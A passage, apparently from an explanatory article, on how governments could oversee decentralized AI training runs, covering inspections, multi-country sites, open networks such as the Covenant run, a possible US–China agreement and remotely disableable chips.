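| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, not test results. The registry would work best if chips could prove their location, which most chips now in use cannot do.

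Because a run like Decoupled DiLoCo continues when a site disappears, Rahman advises authorities to coordinate inspections across the whole suspected network instead of visiting sites one at a time.

### Sites in several countries

If a developer has sites in its home country and two others, its home government can normally order it to stop training at all of them. The other two governments can close only the sites in their own territory, and the run may continue without those. The home country therefore has much more power over the run than a country that only hosts part of it.

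In an open network, the location of whoever runs the admission service or the validator matters more than the locations of the participants. If authorities in one country had stopped a quarter of the active participants in the Covenant run, about 18 would have remained on average, each with a complete copy of the model, and the payments would have attracted replacements. If a run had no central service, governments would need to act together against the participants.

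Barnett thinks that an agreement could start with the United States and China, which dominate AI development, and that each could bring in its allies. The two would have to accept intrusive checks on each other's data centres, including military ones. He points to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. Under a later treaty, the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year from 2011 to 2022, according to Rahman.

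Chips that a government could disable remotely would reduce the need for cooperation on the ground, but Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject them, because only the few states that produce them would have the power to switch them off. Engineers have proposed requiring several governments to consent to a shutdown, though nobody has worked out the details. Ansari cites an estimate that controls inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies had begun when he published his review in April 2026, the controls would be common between late 2031 and 2034. If Epoch AI's trend lines held, which it doubts, training runs over the internet would have caught up with the frontier before then.
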